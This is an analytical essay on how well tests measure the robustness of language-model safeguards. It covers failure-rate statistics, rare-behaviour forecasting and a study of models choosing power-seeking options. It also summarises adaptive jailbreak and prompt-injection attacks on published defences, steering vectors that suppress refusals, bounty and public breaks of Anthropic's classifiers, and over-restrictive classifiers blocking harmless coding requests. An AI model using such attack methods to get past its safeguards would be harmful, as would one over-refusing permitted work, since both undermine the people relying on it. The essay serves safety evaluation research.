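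One such campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose it would succeed against 90% of weak safeguards but only 10% of strong ones. If it fails, a 50% chance that the safeguard is weak drops to 10%. With a fixed list and the earlier failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same drop would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure. But if the experts would also break 85% of strong safeguards, one failed campaign lowers the chance only to 40%. Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the point. To measure the 90% figure, testers would have to run the same campaign against a model they know to be weak. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely have such models, but that almost none report how often their tests succeed against them.

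### When 520 prompts count as fewer

People who write benchmarks often take a modest number of templates and vary the wording. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next version too, so the second refusal adds less information than the first. Kaur borrows a correction from survey research, where interviewers face the same problem when they question several members of one household. It divides the number of prompts by the design effect:

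1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ measures how similarly prompts from the same template behave. At ρ = 0 their outcomes are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they all succeed or all fail together.

If the 520 prompts come from 20 templates with 26 variants each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.5. The test is then equivalent to about 149 independent prompts, which raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 2.0%. Kaur warns that this correction is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. Here, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%, which is lower than the approximate 2.0% but still about twice the bound for 520 independent prompts. If ρ is 1, the test is equivalent to only 20 independent prompts, and the bound is 14%.

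Developers could estimate ρ from results they already have. Kaur looked at nine public reports on leading models, and none gave the information needed to estimate it.

Her example of the confusion this causes is the report on Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found four for which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. Counting these as four failures in 328 trials gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report doesn't include the number of bad responses. If one response to each of the four prompts was bad, the rate per response would be 0.24%. If all five were bad, it would be 1.2%. Users would care about the rate per response, but nobody can calculate it from the published numbers.

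### The same arithmetic in aircraft software

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Civil aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

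In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to check such a requirement by testing. They used the repeated-attempts formula, with inputs to the software in place of an attacker's tries. If the software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours. That is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures.

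Finding and fixing faults improves the software, but the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command-and-control system. By the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the predicted average time to the next failure was 289. By the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units, and the prediction was 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had raised the predicted time to the next failure less than fourfold, probably because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

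Developers who repair the jailbreaks their tests find should probably expect something similar, with the easy ones disappearing first. A repair can also introduce a new weakness. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure, so a developer shouldn't simply add the trials from before the repair to those after it.

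Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, since developers can run thousands of copies at once and an answer takes seconds. Butler and Finelli found that this kind of speed-up makes very high reliability measurable when a system receives few inputs in use, such as one a day, and engineers can test it much faster than that. But a popular language model handles so many requests that a test would need an enormous number of prompts to match even one day's traffic.

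In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini write that cheaper computers had made far longer tests feasible, so other doubts now mattered more, such as whether the program that checks the answers is correct. For a language model, that program is the grader. If a grader recognises only half of the real failures and finds none in 520 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.15% instead of 0.57%, and running more prompts doesn't improve the grader. Littlewood and Strigini also say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, and they object to readers who credited them with a fixed number.

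### Forecasting failures beyond the size of the test

Testers can learn more from the same number of queries by recording more than a pass or a fail for each one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both have drawn a refusal in the test, yet the chance of a harmful answer may be one in a thousand for one and one in a billion for the other. The highest of these probabilities can reveal a risk that a list of passes would not show.

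With a separate probability p_i for every query, the repeated-attempts formula becomes 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). This is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query runs once, and it can be high even if no single query is dangerous. A few queries with unusually high probabilities often dominate it, though, so Jones and colleagues concentrate on predicting how bad the worst query will be in a larger sample:

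1. They measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test.
2. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. In a sample of n queries, the highest score should lie near the point that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n gives ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting back gives the forecast, p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

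(The paper prints the formula for ψ_n with the sign of b reversed, but the version here is the one that follows from the line before it.)

The straight line in step 3 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme end of a distribution takes one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel.

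An invented example shows how quickly the forecasts can rise. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a chance of at least 10^−6 of producing a harmful answer, and the worst query has a chance of 10^−4. With one answer per query, the test would almost certainly find no harmful answers. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4, and under the Gumbel assumption every further tenfold step does the same. The forecast is therefore about 10^−2.67, or one in 460, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about 10^−1.78, or one in 60, for the worst of 100,000.

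To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, so the longest extrapolation was nearly a thousandfold. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%.

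The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Since most were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been off by a factor of thousands or more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, did worse, with an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the worse mistake for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest scores.

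The paper also tested forecasts of misaligned behaviour, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for an assistant in settings such as sales or medicine. It measured how likely each set was to make the same model choose the power-seeking or self-protecting option in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability across the sets were off by 0.05 on average, which is encouraging, but answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it has real tools.

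Measuring elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computation, so in the main experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful text, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for telltale keywords. The forecasts in this experiment correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

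None of these experiments comes near the billions of queries that large services handle. Jones and colleagues expect their line to hold at that scale. It may, but it is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual queries in the test can change its slope, and a small change in slope shifts the prediction more the further the line is extended.

### Estimating rare harms with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues offer a way to estimate the probability that a query draws any harmful answer, using fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. With ordinary sampling, 500 samples have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful answer if the chance of one is one in 10,000. Their method, importance sampling, collects answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then corrects for that version's higher rate of harmful answers.

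To make the unsafe version, they add a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes it away from refusing. They then tune the strength of the push, and how far to blend the unsafe version with the original, so that its harmful answers resemble those that the original would give. Each harmful answer x_i to a query c counts in proportion to how much likelier it is under the original than under the unsafe version:

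estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c)] × h(x_i)

Here k is the number of samples, p is the probability of the answer under the original version, q is its probability under the unsafe version, and h is 1 if the grader calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If 100 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and each of those 100 is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, the estimate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000.

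Angell and colleagues compared these estimates with results from 10,000 ordinary samples per query. The two methods mostly agreed, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In some cases, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The comparison can't check much smaller probabilities, because ordinary sampling usually finds no harmful answers at those rates, and queries where it found none were left out. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as a few in a trillion, and it would be unwise to rely on them.

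Because these estimates take less computation, the researchers could also study the effect of rewording. They had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the most successful rewording raised the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. A developer who had tested only the original wording could have sampled thousands of answers without seeing a failure.

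Angell and colleagues checked whether such estimates can predict the risk from untested requests. They measured a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests and predicted how likely the rest were to include one above a given level of risk. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. Because the sample was random, rewordings of the same request appeared in both groups, so the unmeasured requests closely resembled the measured ones. Requests on entirely new subjects would have been harder to predict.

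The method needs access to the model's weights, which developers have for their own models but outside testers often don't. So far the authors have tried it only on single questions to small models that don't reason at length before answering.

### Future inputs have to resemble the sample

All of these calculations describe the population of requests the testers sampled, so the numbers may not apply if people later send different requests. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and suggest that developers build tests from past usage or a small trial release. Littlewood and Strigini set the same condition for ordinary software. They add that a program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody in 1993 knew how to use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

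If a test leaves out some kinds of request, the real failure rate can be far above the calculated bound, however many requests were tested. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 harmful requests in English, finds no failures, and correctly calculates a bound of 0.03%. If 2% of the harmful requests in real use are in Polish, and the safeguard fails on half of those, the overall failure rate is at least 1%, more than 30 times the bound. Testing a million more English requests would lower the bound without changing the real failure rate. Kaur makes the general point that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a test with no failures places no upper limit on failures in use.

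She also tried to measure how far apart the two are by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another standard list of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Some difference is to be expected, because most of the real queries were presumably ordinary questions, and a list of harmful requests ought to look different from those. A comparison with requests from real attackers would be more useful, because attackers choose inputs they expect to work. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests, and she considers building one more urgent than making the existing benchmarks bigger.

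## Why are safeguards that passed their tests broken later?

Even a large collection of real attackers' requests would soon go out of date, because attackers write new ones when the old ones stop working. A static test can't reproduce this, since it uses a fixed list of inputs written without regard to the safeguard under test. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses the safeguard's responses to change the attack. Many safeguards with excellent static results do badly in adaptive tests, and a safeguard that passes an adaptive test can still be broken later by new attacks, as Anthropic found in 2025.

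### Searching is different from sampling

Suppose a safe has a six-digit code. A random guess opens it one time in a million, and a burglar who tries the codes in order needs about 500,000 tries on average. A second safe has as many codes, but its dial clicks whenever a digit is right. The burglar can now find the digits one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, so 60 tries are always enough. Testing both safes with random codes would give the same failure rate for each and would not show that the second can be opened in a few minutes.

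The same thing in symbols: let F be the set of inputs that get past a safeguard, and D the distribution from which testers draw their prompts. The failure rate is

P(x ∈ F), with x drawn from D

and a clean test puts an upper bound on this probability. An attacker doesn't draw from D. What matters to the attacker is whether F contains anything useful and how long it takes to find, and the bound limits neither. Most chatbots also click a little. From a refusal, a partial answer or a blocked message, an attacker can often work out which change to try next.

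An attacker also needs to find a weakness only once, because they can then reuse it and share or sell it to others. A jailbreak that would almost never appear in a random sample can make up a large share of the harmful traffic a week after somebody posts it online.

### Twelve published safeguards under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the safeguard being tested. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 safeguards.

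The original figures were low because the tests were weak. Researchers commonly reuse attack prompts from earlier work, which were effective against some older model when they were published. Others run a general-purpose search program, but give it little compute and don't adapt it to the safeguard they are testing.

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. Gradient-based programs use a model's internals to calculate which changes to an input would help an attack succeed. Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write better attacks. Search programs select from earlier attempts and vary them. Human attackers rely on ingenuity, and the team recruited them through an online contest with more than 500 participants. In all four, the results of one round of attempts shape the next.

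Two of the safeguards, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to protect against prompt injection by making the user's own request stand out. Static attacks had a success rate as low as 1%. The team's search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and contest participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. RPO adds an optimised instruction to protect against jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning succeeded against it in 98% of cases, and the gradient-based program in 96%. The same kinds of attack worked on the models with and without these three safeguards, so the safeguards apparently stopped the static attacks and little else. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, so grading errors don't explain the results.

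People were better than programs at breaking the safeguards. In the contest, participants succeeded in every scenario, while the static attack succeeded in none. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on image classifiers, where simple programs find mistakes far more reliably than any human. A developer who replaces a static list of attacks with an automated attacker may therefore still overestimate how well a safeguard works.

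The "above 90%" figure is a poor forecast for commercial products, because the team attacked each safeguard alone, whereas most large services use several layers. The team also assumed that attackers had a great deal of computing power and, in some settings, complete access to the model's internals. It wanted to find out whether each safeguard could be broken at all, and left the question of how few resources an attack would need for later work. A safeguard that can be broken with a day of work on a GPU cluster might still stop nearly all realistic attackers. Each safeguard was also tested on roughly the benchmarks that its inventors had chosen, so the figures can't be used to rank the 12.

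Nasr and colleagues hold that a safeguard isn't robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. By that standard, probably no current system is robust, since AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Developers who claim only to make attacks slow and expensive can accept this result and still defend their products, but they then have to measure how much time and money a successful attack takes. A 1% success rate on a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure either.

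### Prompt injection, eight months later

A smaller gap remained in June 2026. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safeguards, including at least three that Nasr and colleagues had attacked, on two small open-weight models. For each safeguard, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the safeguards that had looked strongest against static attacks had success rates of up to 50% against adaptive ones.

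The choice of test cases may explain part of this. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so the researchers ran those on only 40, which they describe as a vulnerable subset. A 50% success rate on those 40 cases means 20 successes, which would be 4.8% of the full set if the same attack failed on the other 380. The real figure is presumably higher, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much. Static rates for the same 40 cases would have been a fairer baseline.

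He and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the safeguards they tested failed. Those safeguards check whether a piece of text looks or behaves like a known injection, but an attacker can reword the text while keeping the same goal. The attacker can't rewrite the user's request, so He and colleagues trained a model to check whether each action it is about to take follows from that request. They also rewarded the program that wrote their training attacks for variety, because such programs tend to find one trick that works and repeat it.

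None of six adaptive attacks then succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. The model also still completed most of its users' tasks. These rates are encouraging, and they come from adaptive tests. But the safeguard's own inventors reported them, and most of the 12 safeguards also had low rates in their inventors' reports before other people attacked them.

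Leading commercial models now resist most static attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories, using four kinds of automated attack. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three AI judges agreed. Both models withstood most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and adaptive attacks, which improved over repeated attempts, caused most of the remaining failures. A developer who now tests a leading model with old disguises is therefore mainly checking for problems that its competitors have also fixed.

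### Constitutional Classifiers: a private test and a public one

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, went through a long adaptive test before anyone broke them. The system had an input classifier and an output classifier. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

For the private test in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's accompanying post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 of those invited took an active part over two months. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to estimate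 the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic says "over 3,000 hours".

Nobody got all ten questions answered, even with half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to that model's, nobody got more than six answered. Participants did extract some harmful information, so in this test the safeguards fully held only against universal jailbreaks.

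One report looked at first like a successful attack, but the researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which could keep sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. Blaming the infrastructure is fair as a judgment of the classifiers, but a user would still have received the text.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be fit for sale. Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. This is the test in which the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The lighter version refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic, a difference that was not statistically significant, and used 23.7% more computing power. Some of the prompts were meant to get around classifiers, but the evaluation was automated, with nobody watching the results and trying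 again.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break its safeguards in a demonstration with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two.

The Decoder (2025) reported that Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 9 February that someone had passed every level but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By 13 February, Anthropic had concluded that one of the four winners had found one. It considered another winner's method borderline because it needed adjustments for some questions and parts of the answer for the last one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

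### Did the public test contradict the private one?

If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate per hour of work, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one per 1,573 hours after 4,720 hours without one. At that rate, another 3,700 hours would produce 2.4 on average. The demonstration produced one, or two counting the borderline case, so the two results would be compatible even if the same people had attacked the same system with the same questions.

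In fact, all three were different. The public demonstration had eight questions on one subject, while the private test had ten on four, and the public apparently faced a later version of the system. Because each participant built on earlier attempts, the hours also weren't independent trials, so the private test probably ruled out less than the calculation suggests. It is still true that its participants failed to find a universal jailbreak in the prototype, but the test never supported the claim that none existed. When Anthropic opened the demonstration, it warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak.

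It is harder to say how much the break reveals about real attackers, because two conditions of the test favoured the participants. First, an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who wanted to make a chemical weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Second, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a commercial service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weakness.

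However, the 3,700 hours were the combined total for all 339 participants, and a single attacker would not need to spend that long. The winners succeeded within a week. Real attackers could take longer, and they would have no reason to report what they found.

### What replaced the first classifiers

Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version of the system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the system that eventually replaced the first generation and the designs that led up to it.

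The main change in the later designs was to judge each answer together with the request that produced it. The old output classifier judged answers alone, and some answers look harmless without the question. The later designs also saved computing power by screening exchanges in two stages. Red-teamers tried to get three of the systems to answer eight target questions, and the researchers counted a serious failure whenever an attack got useful answers to more than five.

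| System | Attack queries | Serious failures | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 226,000 | 2 | One, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty, but experts outside it found some |

The older system did worst on every measure, but the evidence for the improvement is weaker than the number of queries suggests. If the first two systems in the table had the same true failure rate per query, the 15 serious failures would still split at least this favourably by chance about a quarter of the time.

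No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The results differed only because of who was attacking and what tools they used. A developer that had run only the bounty could truthfully have reported that no universal jailbreak was found.

The final system adds the probe on the model's internal activations. It flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, down from 0.38% for the first generation, and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak. By the same rule of three, 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak can't rule out a rate of one per 567 hours. The prototype's testing had supported a stronger bound, and the public still broke its successor. AISI announced its automated technique for attacking the best-defended systems a month after the paper came out, which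 is another reason to treat the 1,700 hours as a record of what one group of people managed at the time.

An attacker who breaks a safeguard doesn't always get the model's full capability. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while using two attacks of the kind that had worked on the older system. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. The researchers expected attackers to find methods that reduced capability less, and OpenAI's automated search has since found one for GPT-5.6 that barely reduced it.

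### Claude Fable 5: what the tests had found

Fable 5's classifiers extend this earlier work to many more requests, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic said in its launch post of 9 June 2026 that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

Anthropic reported that an external bounty had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. An outside partner had sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model had complied with none of them. Outside red-teaming organisations had found no universal jailbreak on long tasks either, although AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing.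 Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* put the total testing time at thousands of hours, shared among the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams.

The public learned of all these results through Anthropic, including those of the outside testers. The remark about AISI means that at least one group was making progress when its time ran out.

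Whether a jailbreak counts as "universal" also depends on which of Anthropic's definitions is used, because the wording changed during June. The launch post defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. The 12 June statement described a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, and by 30 June a method only had to unblock one class of harmful behaviours. A method that only made the model search for vulnerabilities would clearly not be universal under the launch definition, but it might be under the 30 June one.

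### The order of 12 June and the argument about it

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, three days after the launch. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

By Anthropic's account, the letter cited national security but gave no specifics, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The government has apparently not published its reasoning, but its concern is easy to infer from Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the general public from using those abilities. An official who learns that somebody has bypassed the safeguards might well want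 the model offline until it's clear what the jailbreak lets people do.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon report described Fable 5 finding, and could also match the exploit demonstration. Anthropic therefore replied that the technique had exposed no ability particular to Mythos 5. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

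If Anthropic's own tests are right, the outputs in the Amazon report gave an attacker nothing new. The tests don't show whether the same technique could have gotten more help from Fable 5 on a harder target, where the weaker models would fail. To find out, Anthropic would need to have tried the technique on problems that only Mythos 5 can solve, and it doesn't mention such a test in its posts.

Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On 12 June it described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that the model had written exploit code in one case. It may simply have seen more of the evidence by then, but the addition matters because the classifiers are supposed to block exploit development.

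Outsiders disagreed about what had happened. Willison (2026) cites the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who confirmed Anthropic's description of the technique and thought the export controls harmed American cyber defence. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, argued that the guardrails were meant to stop anyone from using Fable 5 for cyberattacks, and that people had bypassed them within days.

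Schneier may have been thinking of the hacker who claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that, according to Anthropic, some of the hacker's examples didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material out of the model. Both statements are Anthropic's own account, and such a review can find only what the reviewers recognise.

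The Amazon finding doesn't contradict the thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, because nobody has claimed that the technique was universal. Schneier describes a stronger claim, which Anthropic had not made, that Fable 5 can't be used for attacks. The finding does contradict that claim, at least if one counts a demonstration of a kind that weaker models can also write.

In the outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with no requests for exploit development, with or without 30 known techniques. Within days, Amazon researchers had a working way to get an exploit out of it. The two results are compatible because the partner tried a fixed set of techniques and the Amazon researchers used one that the safeguards let through. The partner's result therefore did not predict whether the safeguards would hold after the test.

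### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked closely for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5". It also reports that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) stress-tested the new classifiers before their release.

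Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is striking because the government had just treated the safeguards as a threat to national security, but it is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. The government's approval doesn't show who was right about the bypass. Officials may have accepted that it was harmless, or they may have been satisfied because the new classifier blocks it.

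Anthropic does not say how many attempts its figure of over 99% for the reported technique is based on, or how much the testers varied the technique. Repeated attempts could still get through, although Anthropic says the answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure is also closer to a static test result than to an adaptive one.

The repair, a new classifier, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. Fable 5 was already strict by design. At launch, up to 5% of sessions had at least one request redirected to Opus 4.8, though some of those requests were presumably harmful. People had complained that the model was too restrictive even before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

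Anthropic later relaxed its restrictions. It says that the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1, released in September, produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction comes from letting users search for software vulnerabilities, although the model still may not develop exploits for them. Fable 5.1 would therefore do on request most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. This could support Anthropic's claim that the June finding was minor, or it could be a sign that the definition of a failure shifted in the company's favour. The change doesn't show which reading is right, because other models had become more capable in the meantime, and Anthropic judges the risk of finding a vulnerability partly by whether other models can find it too.

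No confirmed universal jailbreak for Fable 5 appears to have become public between the model's return and early October 2026. Researchers have had a reason to look for one, since Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks when it restored access. But researchers in that programme report their findings to Anthropic, which may fix a weakness without announcing it, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that the safeguards have held.

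## Does a test result hold for the system people actually use?

A test result can be accurate for the system testers examined but wrong for the one the public uses. When a developer fixes a weakness that testers found, the resulting system hasn't been tested. The product may also include filters and tools that the testers left out, and its users don't write like people who design tests.

### GPT-5.5's last update

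Around the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI attacked the safeguards OpenAI had built for public use. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how effective the final version was.

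AISI could claim that skilled people with its level of access could find a universal jailbreak in six hours in the version it attacked, but it couldn't say whether the final version had one. OpenAI could report its response to the finding and its own tests of the updates, but it couldn't say that AISI had confirmed the repair. A customer who read both accounts would have known only that AISI had broken an earlier version and that the one on sale was different.

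Given AISI's record with other systems, attackers could probably have broken the final version too, but we can't infer from that record how long it would have held. To measure the effect of the updates, AISI's researchers would have needed to start again on the final version, with at least six hours to attack it, as before. The updates would have gained OpenAI very little if the researchers had found a new jailbreak within a few hours, but if they had still been looking after 40 hours, OpenAI could have claimed a real increase in the effort an attack takes.

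Even without a repair, one name can cover several systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with a setting that runs more computation in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could change the risks. This is a sensible way to save effort, but OpenAI has to make that judgement before seeing the results that might prove it wrong. OpenAI also warns that the card's scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. GPT-5.4's scores in two reports may therefore come from different versions of the model.

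### Which version produced the answers?

Outsiders can't determine whether a test result holds for the released system by reading its answers more carefully. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) argues that even an unbiased judge with an uncontaminated benchmark can't establish which deployment produced the outputs. It cites earlier research in which a commercial service's behaviour changed substantially within months while its name stayed the same. The paper recommends that evaluation reports identify the tested system's components. If the public reports on GPT-5.5 had named each version of the classifier and its settings, readers could at least have seen how much the released version differed from the one that AISI broke.

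Readers of a report like that still have to trust that the developer runs what it says it runs. *CertClaim* (2026) proposes a way to check from outside whether a coding service uses the model it claims to use. Simply comparing answers isn't enough, because a company can legitimately run the same model in several set-ups, such as on different hardware, and the answers will vary a little. A checker that tolerates all of this variation will also accept some modified copies of the model, and one that relies on a single kind of evidence will miss some substitutes.

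*CertClaim* therefore controls the rate of false accusations separately for each authorised set-up, and it collects several kinds of evidence, some of them sensitive to the model's weights. The checker accepts the company's claim only if a single authorised set-up fits all the evidence. Suppose the service's speed fits only set-up A, and its choice of words fits only set-up B. Each observation alone is consistent with the claim, but no authorised set-up fits both, so the checker rejects it.

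A check that confirms which model is running may not detect a change in the classifier that runs alongside it. Such a check would presumably have helped little with GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had changed the safeguards and the same weights may have been running behind every version.

### From one safeguard to a whole product

OpenAI writes that the safeguards for GPT-5.6 "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. This claim is about whole products, but many safety tests examine a model or a filter separately.

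Testing a model without its filters can make a product look less safe than it is. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) ran known jailbreaks through a full sequence of input filter, model and output filter. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter, so earlier studies may have overestimated how often these attacks would succeed in practice. However, a product runs only the filters its developer chose, and an attacker needs only one technique that those filters miss.

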